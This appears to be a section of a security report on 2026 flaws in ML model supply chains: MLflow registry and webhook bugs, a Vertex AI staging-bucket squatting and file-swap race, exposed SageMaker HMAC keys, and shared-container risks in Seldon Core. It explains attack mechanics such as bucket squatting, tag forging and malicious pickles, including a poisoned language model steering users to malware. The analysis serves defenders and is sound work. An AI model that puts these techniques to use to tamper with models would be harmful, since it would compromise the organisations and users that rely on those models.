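In CVE-2026-69148, the attacker creates a registry entry that points to existing files and doesn't change the files themselves, unlike in the flaws described so far.

MLflow keeps the files from each training job under a record called a run. Someone registering a model version can name the run that produced it and give the address of its files. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69148* explains that MLflow checked whether the address was inside that run's folder, but not whether the person had permission to read the run. The fraud analyst could therefore create a model, register a version that pointed to credit-score's private training run, and use that version to download files that MLflow would have refused to provide directly. Since version 3.15.0, MLflow checks for read permission on the run before it looks at the address.

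This flaw let an attacker read files but not change them, so it couldn't poison a model by itself. But the attacker could use a copy of the real model to prepare a convincing replacement, or search the training files for passwords.

The flaw also shows that a registry entry proves little about the files behind it. Before the fix, a user could be the rightful owner of a model version without having any right to its files. Even now, as SecureLayer7 describes the fix, read permission on a run is enough to register a version that points to it, and someone else may still have permission to change the run's files. If a reviewer at the bank approves such a version because they trust its owner, they are also trusting everyone who can write to the original run.

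MLflow has had trouble with this pointer before. GitLab lists several flaws in which a model version could point to files on the server's disk, including one in version 3.9.0 that let people without an account read those files. That version skipped its address check if the request labeled the new model version as a prompt, another kind of item the registry stores.

### The attacks on MLflow servers in August 2026

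Criminals attacked MLflow servers in 2026 through a different flaw, CVE-2026-64849, and the only reported purpose was to steal credentials. The flaw is a server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make the server send web requests on the attacker's behalf. It is in MLflow's webhooks, which notify other systems when something in the registry changes. Arghire explained in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (2026) that anyone who could reach a default MLflow server could use webhooks without logging in, and that the server returned the response to the attacker.

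The valuable target is the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can collect temporary credentials for its role. Outsiders can't reach it directly, but an MLflow server on that machine often can. Version 3.10.0 added a protection against such requests. According to MITRE (2026), attackers could get around it because MLflow followed redirects and looked up the destination again after checking it, so the request could go to an address MLflow hadn't checked.

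MLflow released the fix in version 3.15.0 on July 31, before the attacks became known. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) dates the disclosure to August 2. The flaw received its CVE number on August 17. Within hours, the security company watchTowr saw widespread scanning for exposed servers, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026). CISA confirmed the exploitation on August 19 by adding the flaw to that catalog, and gave federal agencies two weeks to patch.

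Attackers could exploit this flaw without an account or a victim who would load the model, both of which the upload flaw required. CISA judged that they could automate the attack, which helps explain why they moved so quickly.

None of these reports describes an altered model. Arghire and Security Affairs mention only stolen credentials and secrets, and the advisories for the upload flaw, the temporary directories and CVE-2026-69148 report no real attacks. But there is no sign that anyone compared the models on the affected servers with known good copies. Arghire quotes watchTowr's advice to review audit logs and look for exposed credentials, and that advice doesn't include checking models.

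Revoking the stolen credentials would be a sensible extra step. A server that relays uploads needs permission to write to the artifact store. If it gets that permission from its cloud role, the stolen credentials may give an attacker write access to every model there. The attacker could then replace files directly in S3, as IBM did, and upgrading MLflow wouldn't stop them while the credentials remained valid.

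## The Vertex AI flaw that diverted models during upload

A flaw in Google's Vertex AI let an attacker replace a model without the stolen key or ordinary account needed to do so in SageMaker or MLflow. Under certain conditions, the victim's software sent a new model to storage that the attacker owned, and the attacker could swap the file before Vertex AI collected it.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the flaw and published it on June 16, 2026. The team had used a large language model to search Google's code for places where details of a customer's project determined which cloud resources the code used. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrates the whole attack in a test environment, from creating an empty bucket to running code in a serving container.

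### A bucket name that anyone could work out

The flaw was in the Vertex AI SDK for Python, a software development kit that runs on the customer's side, such as on a laptop or in a training job. Suppose the bank sets up a new Google Cloud project for a mortgage model. A data scientist trains the model on a laptop and calls the SDK's upload function to register it. The files must be in Google's cloud storage for Vertex AI to use them, so the SDK copies them to a *staging bucket* and then gives the registry their address.

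Developers could name a staging bucket themselves. If they didn't, the SDK built a name from the project ID and the region, and checked whether Google's storage service already had a bucket with that name. The SDK created the bucket if it didn't exist, and otherwise used the existing one without checking who owned it.

That was a mistake because bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud. An attacker could work out the name the bank's SDK would choose, create that bucket first in their own project, and wait. Security researchers call this *bucket squatting*.

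The attacker had to open the bucket to anyone with a Google Cloud identity so that the bank's data scientist could write the model there. Vertex AI also had to read the model, which it does through a service agent, an account that Google manages. Because both had permission, the upload would finish without errors and look normal to the data scientist.

### The race to swap the file

In IBM's attack on SageMaker, the attacker could overwrite a model at any time before a deployment. On Vertex AI, the attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before the service agent read it. After that, changing the file in the staging bucket had no effect, presumably because Vertex AI deploys from its own copy.

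Nobody could do this by hand, so Unit 42 used a cloud function, a small program that Google Cloud runs automatically when a file arrives in a bucket. Hadad gives the timing from the demonstration:

| Time after upload | Event | File in the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The victim's SDK uploads the model | Original, 601 bytes |
| 804 ms | The attacker's function detects the model | Original, 601 bytes |
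| 1,433 ms | The function replaces the model | Malicious, 2,945 bytes |
| 2,460 ms | Vertex AI's service agent reads the file | Malicious, 2,945 bytes |

The function finished with about a second to spare. Hadad doesn't give a success rate over repeated attempts or any results for large models, so it is hard to know how often the function would finish in time. But a failed attempt would do little harm to the attacker, because the genuine model would go into the registry as usual and the function could run again at the next upload.

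The function downloaded the original model before replacing it, so the attacker would have a copy even if the swap failed. A data-only format wouldn't have prevented this theft.

### What the code in the container could reach

The victim then deployed the model with ordinary SDK calls and one of Google's prebuilt scikit-learn containers. The container loaded the file with joblib, a library that uses pickle, and the attacker's code ran before the container checked the loaded object's type. The code collected the container's environment variables, requested a temporary credential from the cloud metadata service, and sent both to a server that Unit 42 controlled.

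The credential belonged to a service account, Google's term for an identity that software runs under. This account was in a *tenant project*, which Google owns and uses to run Vertex AI for customers. The credential had the broadest scope in Google Cloud, but that alone proves little, because a scope only sets an upper limit and the account's permissions determine what it can actually do. Unit 42 therefore tested the credential and found that it could:

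- read the files of other models deployed through the same tenant project, including a complete TensorFlow model with its weights;
- list every dataset and table name in the victim's BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and see who had access to each dataset;
- read the tenant project's logs, which contained the names of computing clusters, details of other active deployments and the addresses of Google's internal container images.

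Hadad doesn't report reading the contents of any BigQuery table, changing another deployed model or reaching another customer's models. In the report's subtitle, "cross-tenant" means that an attacker in one customer's project runs code in the infrastructure that serves another customer. At the bank, the attacker might learn that a table of mortgage applicants exists and which accounts can read it, but would still have to take over one of those accounts to read it. Code in the container could presumably also read applications as they arrived for scoring, as Hawkins described for Azure, although Hadad didn't test this.

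According to Google Cloud's documentation, the default account for these containers can read the model files that Vertex AI provides, and customers should not rely on it to have any other permissions. That is the minimum, and Unit 42 found that the account could do considerably more. Customers can't change the default account's permissions, so the bank couldn't have tightened them even if it had known about the extra access.

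Hadad describes two fixes, both to the upload, and doesn't mention any change to the account's permissions. A malicious model that reached Vertex AI by another route might therefore still get the same access.

### Which uploads were at risk

The attacker needed a Google Cloud project, which could belong to any organization, and the victim's project ID. These IDs aren't secret. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-2473* lists public code repositories, configuration files and developer documentation among the places they appear.

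The victim also had to upload files from outside Google's cloud storage without naming a staging bucket. The SDK has staged local files automatically since December 2021, when Google merged Ark-kun's *Support uploading local models* (2021), which was meant to spare developers several manual steps. A training job that writes its model directly to the bank's own bucket and registers that address does not need the default bucket.

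Finally, the bucket name had to be unclaimed. A project's first default upload normally created the bucket inside that project, and after that nobody else could take the name. The risk was therefore greatest for new projects, like the bank's mortgage project, and for older projects starting to use Vertex AI in another region. An attacker could have created buckets for many project IDs in advance and waited to see which received a model.

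It is less clear which versions of the SDK had the flaw. Unit 42 confirmed it in 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the latest version at the time. Google's *Changelog* (2026) for the SDK lists no change to staging buckets in 1.139.0, which suggests the flaw is older. An example in Ark-kun's 2021 change already shows a bucket apparently named after the developer's project. The changelog also lists no fix in 1.141.0 through 1.143.0. Nobody seems to have published tests of these other versions, but a team that used any version before 1.144.0 should assume that version was vulnerable.

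### Two fixes and no CVE

Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on March 5, 2026, and Google gave it the highest priority and severity within five days. Version 1.144.0, released on March 31, added a random string to the default bucket name so that attackers could no longer predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on April 15, added a check that the bucket belongs to the caller's project. This check corrects the underlying mistake and should protect an upload even if an attacker learns the random name. Unit 42 recommends upgrading to 1.148.0 or later and always specifying a staging bucket.

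Google couldn't install these fixes for its customers because the SDK runs on customers' own machines. The Hacker News, a security news site, advises teams to check the SDK version in notebooks, automated build jobs and training pipelines as well as in production. In the bank's case, the machine that matters is the data scientist's laptop, which is easy to forget.

The flaw appears to have no CVE number, so teams that rely on a vulnerability scanner may get no warning. Some reports do give it a number. Daily Security Review, for example, uses CVE-2026-2473, which belongs to an earlier flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, the part of the platform that records training runs.

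Unit 42's flaw is separate from CVE-2026-2473, which Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe as a bucket-squatting flaw in Vertex AI Experiments that affected releases from 1.21.0 until 1.133.0 fixed it. Google released 1.133.0 on January 8 and published the bulletin on February 20. Unit 42 found its flaw in versions released after both dates and reported it two weeks after the bulletin.

The fixes also differed. In January, Google made developers specify a storage location or a staging bucket when they saved a model to an experiment. In April, according to the changelog, it added the ownership check to the separate function that uploads models to the registry. Google's bulletins on Vertex AI, now under the platform's new name, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, don't list the flaw that Unit 42 found.

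Reporters probably confused the two flaws because both came from predictable bucket names and let an outsider steal or poison a model and run code. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026) repeats Google's statement that customers don't need to do anything about the Experiments flaw. A team that applied this advice to the upload flaw might keep using version 1.140.0 and remain exposed, believing that Google had fixed the problem in 1.133.0.

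The January fix also shows that Google knew about this kind of mistake in the SDK before Unit 42's report. It had removed the risky default from one function while another still had it.

### Looking for a diverted model

The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no exploitation of the flaw. That is only somewhat reassuring, because the squatted bucket and the function that swaps the file are both in the attacker's project, where Unit 42 would have had trouble seeing them. Google could search for such buckets much more easily, but neither Unit 42 nor The Hacker News mentions whether it did.

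The bank has the same problem. A rule that flags overwrites of a registered model's file would work well against IBM's attack on SageMaker, but it depends on logs from the bucket where the overwriting happens, and in the Vertex AI attack those logs belong to the attacker.

The bank can still check its own list of buckets, which is quick and doesn't require logs from the time of the upload. If the data scientist used an old SDK version without naming a staging bucket, the default bucket should be in the bank's project. If it isn't there and nobody at the bank deleted it, the upload may have gone to someone else's bucket.

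As with MLflow, upgrading won't repair a model that an attacker has already swapped. But the original is still on the data scientist's laptop, since the SDK only uploaded a copy. The data scientist can upload it again with a fixed version of the SDK and deploy it to replace the swapped one.

### Why the digest has to come from the training machine

The Vertex AI attack swapped the model before it was registered, unlike IBM's attack, where the swap came after registration and a digest recorded at registration would have exposed it.

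Suppose the bank's approval process computes a digest of the file that Vertex AI has collected and records that digest as the approved value. At 2,460 milliseconds that file is already the attacker's, so every later check would compare the malicious file with its own digest and find a match. Signing the file at this stage would be worse, because the attacker's model would then carry the bank's signature.

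Computing the digest sooner after the upload doesn't reliably help. In Unit 42's run, a program that read the file back from the bucket after one second would have received the original, but after two seconds it would have received the replacement. A checksum on the transfer wouldn't help either, because the attacker changed the file after it had arrived undamaged.

The machine that produced the model therefore has to compute the reference digest from the saved file before uploading it. In the bank's case, that machine is the data scientist's laptop. The laptop also has to sign the digest or send it by a separate route, because the attacker controls the staging bucket.

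The file then has to be checked against this digest before it is loaded. In Unit 42's test, Google's prebuilt container loaded the model automatically, which left the customer no obvious place to add a check. The bank might need to build its own serving container that computes the file's digest and loads the model only if the two digests match. Given the original digest from the laptop, that container would have rejected the 2,945-byte file before running any of the attacker's code.

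## Amazon's integrity check for SageMaker models and its exposed keys

Amazon already checked some SageMaker models inside the container just before loading them. The SageMaker Python SDK, which customers use to train and deploy models from their own code, attached an HMAC to the pickled files it uploaded to S3. The program that later downloaded a file recomputed the HMAC and refused to load the file if it didn't match. This check could have stopped IBM's replacement of model.pkl. But anyone who can read the key can forge an HMAC, and the SDK kept its keys in settings that many people in a customer's AWS account could read. Amazon disclosed this mistake three times in 2026, each time for a different part of the SDK.

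### What the check catches when the key is secret

Suppose the bank deploys credit-score with ModelBuilder, the part of the SDK that packages a model for serving. ModelBuilder pickles the model into a file F, generates a random key K, and computes a tag t = HMAC(K, F). It writes t to metadata.json, which goes to S3 with the model, and passes K to the serving container. Before loading the model, the container computes the HMAC of the file it downloaded and compares the result with t.

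Now an attacker who can write to the bucket replaces F with a malicious file, F′. The table shows three ways to try this, using made-up tags shortened to four characters.

| What the attacker writes to the bucket | Tag in metadata.json | Tag the container computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F′ | 4f9a | c207 | The container refuses to load F′ |
| F′ and a guessed tag | 81b3 | c207 | The container refuses to load F′ |
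| F′ and HMAC(K, F′) | c207 | c207 | The container loads F′ and runs the attacker's code |

The tag t has 256 bits, so a guess has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching. The attacker can overwrite t as easily as F, but needs the key K to compute a tag that matches the new F. With K, this takes one short computation, and the container can't distinguish the result from a tag that ModelBuilder made.

The container also needs K, and the SDK supplied it as an environment variable, a named setting that a program can read while it runs. SageMaker keeps these settings in the model's record and returns them when someone looks the record up. Anyone who could read the record could therefore read K, and people often need that access for ordinary work.

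### The key for remote functions

The first disclosure, on February 2, involved functions rather than registered models. A data scientist can mark a Python function with "@remote", and SageMaker runs it as a training job on a larger machine. The SDK uploads the function and its arguments to S3, and the job loads them and runs the function. The job then uploads the result, which the data scientist's laptop loads. According to AWS's *Invoke a remote function*, the SDK uses cloudpickle for both the arguments and the result, so loading either can run code.

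The SDK protected these files with an HMAC and put the key in the job's environment variables. GCVE's *GHSA-RJRP-M2JW-PV9C* (2026), a copy of Amazon's advisory in a public vulnerability database, explains that anyone allowed to look up a training job could read the key. An attacker who could also write to the job's files in S3 could forge the function to run code in the job, or forge the result to run code on the data scientist's laptop.

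Amazon fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-1777, in versions 3.2.0 and 2.256.0 of the SDK. It fixed both major versions because version 2 still gets critical bug fixes and security updates, although Amazon recommends version 3, according to AWS's *Version Lifecycle*.

The advisory doesn't ask customers to rebuild anything, which makes sense because each call to a remote function starts a new job with new files. The only workaround it gives is for self-signed certificates and seems to address a different flaw. A team that couldn't upgrade would have had to work out for itself that it should restrict who could look up jobs and write to the jobs' files.

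NVD's *CVE-2026-1777 Detail* (2026) calls the exposed key the "ModelBuilder HMAC signing key". This is probably a mistake, since the advisory describes only remote functions. The name could mislead a team into thinking the February release had fixed ModelBuilder, which had the same problem until Amazon released another fix.

### ModelBuilder's key and Triton's missing check

AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026), published on May 14, disclosed that ModelBuilder's key was exposed too. Looking up a deployable model, an endpoint's configuration, or a model package (a numbered version in the registry) returned the key in plain text. A colleague who could only read the registry could therefore read the key that protected the model, but would also need write access to the model's files in S3 to use it.

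IBM's attack used almost the same permissions. Hawkins's attacker looked up a deployable model to find its file. If the model had been built with an affected version of ModelBuilder, the reply to that lookup would also have contained the HMAC key K. The attacker would then have needed one more step to get past the HMAC check, but no further access.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3059* (2026) lists five types of model server that this flaw affected, including TorchServe and TensorFlow Serving. Nvidia's model server, Triton, is also on the list, but it had a second, worse flaw (CVE-2026-8597). Its handler, the code that loads the model in the container, didn't check the file at all. An attacker needed only write access to the model's files, and according to GCVE's *GHSA-RQ6V-X3J8-7QGF* (2026), a malicious file would run at the next "container lifecycle event", such as a restart.

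Amazon's developers had known about the missing check. According to an early description of *Fix* (2026), a code change by the Amazon developer pravali96, Triton's handler contained a "to do" comment about the gap, while the handlers for the other servers already had the check. The same description mentions that the SDK used a fixed key, "dummy secret key for onnx backend", for models exported to Triton in the ONNX format. Anyone could read this key in the SDK's public source code, but this did no harm because those models contained no pickle to protect.

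The description was public in March, several weeks before the bulletin. It explained that anyone who could look up a model could extract the key and forge a tag for a malicious pickle. Attackers could therefore have learned about the problem before most customers did, as with MLflow's upload flaw.

Both flaws affected SDK versions 2.199.0 through 2.257.1 and 3.0.0 through 3.7.1. Amazon fixed them in 2.257.2 and 3.8.0, but upgrading doesn't change existing models. AWS recommends rebuilding every model made with an affected version of ModelBuilder, because the model's record may still contain the old key. Triton models need rebuilding to get the new check, presumably because each one keeps the handler it was built with.

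### A fix that removed the key

Amazon stopped using a key, although it could have kept the HMAC and moved K somewhere only the container could read it. pravali96's final version of the change replaces the HMAC with an ordinary SHA-256 digest, and another change by pravali96 does the same in version 2 of the SDK. According to the earlier description, Amazon had already made this switch for remote functions in February.

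The new check in AWS's *Source code for sagemaker.serve.validations.check_integrity* computes the model file's digest and compares it with the expected digest in metadata.json. Because metadata.json is stored in S3 with the model, an attacker who can write there can replace both files so that the digests match.

The change leaves no HMAC key to steal, but it also makes some attacks easier. Before it, someone who could write to the bucket but couldn't look up the model had no way to forge a tag, except on Triton. Now that person can pass the check on any of these servers. If the bank discovered a stolen AWS key and removed the key's SageMaker permissions but forgot its S3 permissions, the HMAC might have stopped the attacker, but the digest wouldn't.

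For Triton, the fix doesn't fully solve the problem that AWS described. The attacker in the bulletin can write to the model's files, so they can update the digest along with the model. The new check would still catch a careless replacement, or one by an attacker who could write to the model file but not to metadata.json.

pravali96 is open about this limit, writing that the check "still detects accidental corruption" and that the HMAC had given "a false sense of security". That is a reasonable case for removing a key that many people could read. But AWS's bulletin says only that the issues "have been addressed", and a customer could easily take this to mean that the SDK now detects deliberate tampering.

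The Triton change does avoid the gap between checking and loading a model that MLflow's shared download folders had, because the handler loads the same in-memory copy that it checked.

Amazon doesn't appear to have strengthened ModelBuilder's integrity check since then. The version 3.17.0 documentation for *sagemaker.serve.validations* still describes it as a SHA-256 hash. For these models, the main protection against a replaced file is still restricting who can write to S3. AWS recommends limiting that access to trusted users and watching for unexpected changes.

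### Keys stored in pipeline definitions

The September disclosure led to a stronger fix, but not for models. A SageMaker pipeline is a stored series of steps, such as preparing data, training a model and registering it. A developer can turn a Python function into a step by marking it with "@step". The SDK then pickles the function and uploads it to S3, much as it does for a remote function.

A pipeline may run every night for months, so the SDK saved the HMAC key in the pipeline's definition. AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026), published on September 1, explains that anyone with permission to look up the pipeline could read the key. Anyone who could also overwrite the function in S3 could run their own code in another user's pipeline in the same AWS account.

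The flaw could lead to a poisoned registry even though it involves a function rather than a registered model. Suppose the bank's Monday night training job is a pipeline. An attacker forges the training function so that it trains a normal classifier but adds a malicious command to the file when saving it. The pipeline then registers this file as version 8. Recording a digest on the training machine wouldn't help, because the file is malicious from the moment it is saved.

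Since version 3.11.0, the SDK has signed functions and their arguments with ECDSA, a type of digital signature. AWS's *Source code for sagemaker.core.remote_function.job* shows that, for a remote function, the data scientist's machine generates a new key pair for each job, signs the files with the private key, and sends only the public key to SageMaker. Looking up the job therefore no longer helps an attacker forge a function.

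The attacker might try to replace the public key instead. Changing the key in a pipeline requires permission to edit that pipeline, and someone with that permission could add a malicious step without touching the key. The new design therefore stops the attacker AWS describes, who has only lookup rights and write access to S3.

The SDK still stores the public key in a variable called REMOTE_FUNCTION_SECRET_KEY, so a security team searching for leaked keys could mistake a fixed job for a vulnerable one. According to a comment in the code, the SDK also still generates an old-style random key because Amazon's feature store software, which manages input data for models, needs it. In ordinary remote jobs, the public key then replaces this random key. The comment doesn't make clear whether feature store jobs still expose the random key.

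According to AWS's *sagemaker.core.remote_function.core.serialization*, the job checks a signature on the function and arguments it receives, but the data scientist's machine checks only a plain SHA-256 digest on the results and error reports it gets back. An attacker who can overwrite both a result and its digest could apparently still run code on that machine, as the February advisory warned.

The September fix also depends on the SDK version. In version 2, Amazon only removed the stored key, and it had already done so in 2.256.0, the release that fixed the February flaw. But pipelines registered with an older version kept their keys, and AWS didn't tell customers to update them until September. A team that upgraded promptly in February could therefore have left an exposed key in its nightly pipeline for another seven months.

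The September bulletin lists every version 3 release before 3.11.0 as affected, even though Amazon is supposed to have removed the HMAC from remote functions in 3.2.0. Perhaps the February change missed the copy of the key in pipeline definitions. Whatever the reason, version 3 users need at least 3.11.0.

Upgrading the SDK is enough to fix remote functions, but for an existing pipeline, a team also has to register its definition again with the new version. For teams that can't upgrade yet, AWS suggests limiting who can look up pipelines and giving each user a separate S3 location. Separate locations help because the SDK otherwise puts everyone's functions in the account's default SageMaker bucket, where colleagues may be able to overwrite each other's files.

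| Flaw | What the check protected | Access the attacker needed | Fixed versions | What existing users had to rebuild | What replaced the HMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1777, February | Remote functions and their results | Look up training jobs; write to their S3 files | 3.2.0 and 2.256.0 | Nothing mentioned | A plain digest |
| CVE-2026-8596, May | ModelBuilder models, including registered ones | Look up models; write to their S3 files | 3.8.0 and 2.257.2 | All models made with affected versions | A plain digest |
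| CVE-2026-8597, May | Nothing; Triton models had no check | Write to the model's S3 files | 3.8.0 and 2.257.2 | Triton models made with affected versions | A plain digest, where there had been no check |
| CVE-2026-83551, September | Functions in pipelines | Look up pipelines; write to their S3 files | 3.11.0 and 2.256.0 | Pipelines with "@step" functions | Signatures in version 3; a plain digest in version 2 |

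A team on version 2 needs 2.257.2 or later to have all the fixes, because 2.256.0 still has both of the May flaws.

### How serious the flaws are

To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker needs a working AWS identity and permission to change the victim's files. Someone with that access can already delete a model or make its predictions wrong. The HMAC was also an extra protection that many SageMaker models never had. Models that teams packaged by hand, without ModelBuilder, were already exposed to a replaced pickle, and these disclosures did not change that risk.

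As in the other attacks, the attacker gains the victim's execution role. The impact depends on how the company divides its permissions. If a small team shares one role for everything, its members gain very little from the attack. If several teams share a bucket but have different roles, the flaw removes the separation between them.

All four flaws have the same CVSS 3.1 inputs and an official score of 7.2, lower than MLflow's 9.0. stack.watch's *Amazon SageMaker SDK v3.11.0/v2.256.0* (2026) lists the inputs for the September flaw, which show that the attacker needs high privileges and that the harm stays within the vulnerable component. MLflow's upload flaw was rated worse on both inputs.

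The "high" privileges rating is debatable. It normally means that an attacker needs something close to an administrator's control, but looking up models and writing files to S3 are routine work for a data scientist. Amazon's records for the February flaw are also inconsistent. Under CVSS 4.0, a newer version of the scoring system, the advisory that GCVE copied lists low privileges, but the record in NVD lists high. With low privileges and the other inputs unchanged, the CVSS 3.1 score would be 8.8.

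CVSS 4.0 also ranks the two May flaws in an odd order. OSV's *CVE-2026-8596* (2026) gives the exposed ModelBuilder key 8.5, while OSV's *CVE-2026-8597* (2026) gives Triton's missing check 6.4. The scores differ only because the ModelBuilder flaw reveals secret information in the vulnerable component, the key, and the Triton flaw doesn't. But the Triton flaw takes fewer permissions to exploit and leads to the same code execution, so a team that runs Triton should treat it as at least as urgent.

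There is little sign that criminals have used these flaws. On May 15, CISA recorded no known exploitation of the ModelBuilder flaw and judged that attackers couldn't easily automate an attack (assessment reproduced in GCVE, 2026). For most companies, the MLflow webhook flaw was more urgent because attackers were already exploiting it and didn't need an account. The SageMaker flaws matter most in large shared AWS accounts, where many people can read model records and write to the same buckets.

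## What a malicious model could reach inside Seldon Core and KServe

Most of the attacks described so far aim to run code in a serving container. What the attacker can do next depends on the container's other contents and what it can reach. JFrog examined this in two open-source serving systems, KServe and Seldon Core, and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. The researchers could easily run code in both by uploading a malicious model. In KServe that code couldn't reach any other model, but in Seldon Core all the models were in the same container.

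### One container per model, or one for all of them

KServe loaded each model in its own pod, a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together. JFrog's researchers couldn't use a malicious model in one pod to reach any datasets or another pod's model.

Suppose the bank serves credit-score alongside a minor model that predicts how busy each branch will be. In KServe, an attacker who poisons the branch model can run code in that model's pod. In a shared Seldon Core container, the same attacker could also alter credit-score or copy it to an outside server. Credit-score is then only as safe as the least protected model in its container. For example, the bank might require two reviewers for changes to credit-score but none for changes to the branch model.

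The attacker may only need to upload a new model, not replace an existing one. JFrog points out that uploading almost always takes fewer privileges than editing. In a shared container, permission to add a model can be enough to change all the others.

In JFrog's example of such a change, a language model recommends the attacker's malware when users ask for the best Python package for computer vision. Checking the model's files in the registry or the bucket would not reveal the change, because the attacker altered only the copy on the server.

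It isn't clear which version of Seldon Core JFrog tested. JFrog's slides show a configuration file for version 1, but the company Seldon presented version 2 as a solution to the problems users had with running each model separately. This suggests that running models together became standard only in version 2. Seldon kept updating version 1 afterward, as its *release 1.19.0* shows, so a team on either version should check how its installation groups models.

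KServe's better result also depends on the setup. An announcement from KServe (2023) describes ModelMesh as its "multi-model serving backend", so models served through ModelMesh may not be as separate as the ones JFrog tested.

### What a container doesn't contain

Containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system. If the kernel has a flaw that lets an ordinary program take full control, code in one container may be able to take over the machine and every other container on it. JFrog gives CVE-2022-0185 as an example. Some of these flaws depend on kernel features that a well-configured container blocks, so JFrog's claim that every Linux flaw of this kind lets code escape a container is a little too strong. JFrog suggested packing an exploit for such a flaw into a malicious model, but doesn't report trying it on KServe.

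According to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik of the security company Wiz used malicious models to cross security boundaries at Hugging Face and Replicate. Both companies run models for many customers, which made them "attractive targets for attackers", according to the abstract of the researchers' 2024 Black Hat talk, *Isolation or Hallucination?*

An attacker often does not need to escape the container, because malicious code inside it can already use its execution role. For example, in separate research on Vertex AI, Unit 42 found that custom jobs ran under an identity that could by default access all of a project's storage and BigQuery datasets.

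A shared cloud role could undo KServe's separation between pods. KServe's helper program downloads the model, so the server shouldn't need access to the bucket. But if the helper and the server run under the same cloud role, a malicious model may be able to use that role to read every model in the bucket. If the role can also write to the bucket, the attacker can replace models that run in other pods and wait for those pods to restart. JFrog doesn't say what cloud permissions its test pods had.

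A poisoned model could also get around isolation through the network. JFrog found that Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, in their default configurations, let anyone who could reach them over the network run code. The platforms were meant to run on a trusted network or behind a login system that the customer added. A poisoned model is already inside that network. If the bank ran one of these platforms in the same cluster as KServe, code in the branch model's pod might be able to submit a job to the platform without a kernel exploit. Kubernetes lets pods connect to each other by default, so the bank would have to add rules to block this traffic.

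Isolation cannot protect the requests sent to the poisoned model. Malicious code in credit-score's container can read each loan application and change each prediction. Blocking outgoing connections makes it harder to send the applications elsewhere, but the container still has to return predictions. If an attacker can send requests to the model, the code might be able to hide stolen data in the replies.

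### From one laptop to every machine that loads a model

In JFrog's scenario, an attacker uses a malicious public model to get into a data scientist's laptop, then moves to the registry and from there to every machine that loads a model. The attacker could take over the registry if it has no login, if the laptop holds a password for it, or if it has a software flaw. The password seems the most likely route at the bank. It could be easy to find, since JFrog's slides show an MLflow server's address, username and password all stored as environment variables.

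JFrog later found real flaws that could be used for the third route. Its *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) describes one in Weave, a toolkit from the company Weights & Biases. Any logged-in user could read files from across the server, including a database file that held access keys in plain text. With an administrator's key from that file, the user could take over the Weights & Biases server and its model registry. Weave 0.50.8 fixed the flaw.

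The other flaw was in ZenML Cloud, a hosted service for machine learning pipelines. A user with view-only access to a customer's ZenML server could create a role with administrator rights over it, because ZenML didn't check that the new role and the server belonged to the same organization. The attacker could then read the server's stored secrets, which might include the password for the artifact store. ZenML fixed the flaw promptly, but it got no CVE because it was in a hosted service.

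The table separates what JFrog demonstrated from what it proposed, both for this scenario and for attacks that start on a serving system.

| Step | What JFrog reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A data scientist loads a malicious public model | A test Keras file that ran code when loaded, and malicious models on Hugging Face aimed at data scientists | Demonstrated |
| The attacker uses a stored password to take over the registry | A description of why a data scientist would have one | Proposed |
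| The attacker uses a flaw to take over the registry | Flaws in Weave and ZenML Cloud that could give administrator rights | Flaws demonstrated; use in this scenario proposed |
| The attacker adds code to every registered model | A description of what an attacker could do next | Proposed |
| The code spreads to everyone who loads the models | An "ML Worm" demo listed in the slides, with no written results | Unclear |
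| An uploaded model runs code in a serving container | Code execution in both KServe and Seldon Core | Demonstrated |
| The code escapes from KServe through the kernel | An example of a suitable flaw | Proposed |
| The code alters or copies other models in Seldon Core | Models sharing one container | Sharing demonstrated; attacks proposed |

The missing steps are plausible, because IBM overwrote a registered model in SageMaker and an attacker with administrator rights could do the same to every model. No published work shows how far or how fast the infection would spread in a real company, where some servers may rarely reload their models and some models may be in data-only formats.

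JFrog calls the result a worm, malware that spreads by itself from machine to machine. With only one registry, though, most of the damage comes from the first takeover, because everyone who loads a model gets the code directly from that registry. Further spread matters more if an infected machine can access a second registry, such as another department's.

Suppose that during cleanup the bank restores all its models from clean copies but misses one infected laptop that still has a working registry password. Malicious code on that laptop could reinfect the registry the same night. Before restoring the models, the bank should therefore revoke every credential that could change the registry, and issue new ones only to machines it has checked or rebuilt. Serving containers only need to read models, so giving them read-only access would stop them from reinfecting the registry.

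### Seldon Core since 2024

Seldon Core 2 still puts many models on one server, which Seldon's *Multi-Model Serving* describes as "enabled by design". The main benefit is that models can share expensive hardware such as GPUs. A scheduler looks for a server with the right software and enough free memory, so the bank might not choose which models run beside credit-score. Seldon's *MLServer* explains that MLServer, one of the two model servers Seldon Core 2 uses, can run several models "within the same process". A malicious model in that process might be able to change another model in memory without touching its files.

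The server also keeps copies of models on disk. By default, it accepts models that need up to 10% more memory in total than it has requested. When memory runs short, it unloads the model that has gone longest without a request, and later reloads it from the disk copy rather than the original storage. If malicious code can write to those copies, credit-score could load an altered file even though the bank checked the original download. Restoring the file in the bucket wouldn't repair the disk copy.

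No patch will stop models from sharing a server, because the sharing is an inherent weakness in JFrog's sense, but the bank could keep credit-score on a server of its own. The scheduler matches the requirements in each model's configuration to labels on the servers, so the bank could reserve a label for credit-score. An attacker who can submit a model could give it the same requirement and have it placed on the same server, so the bank would also have to control who can use that label.

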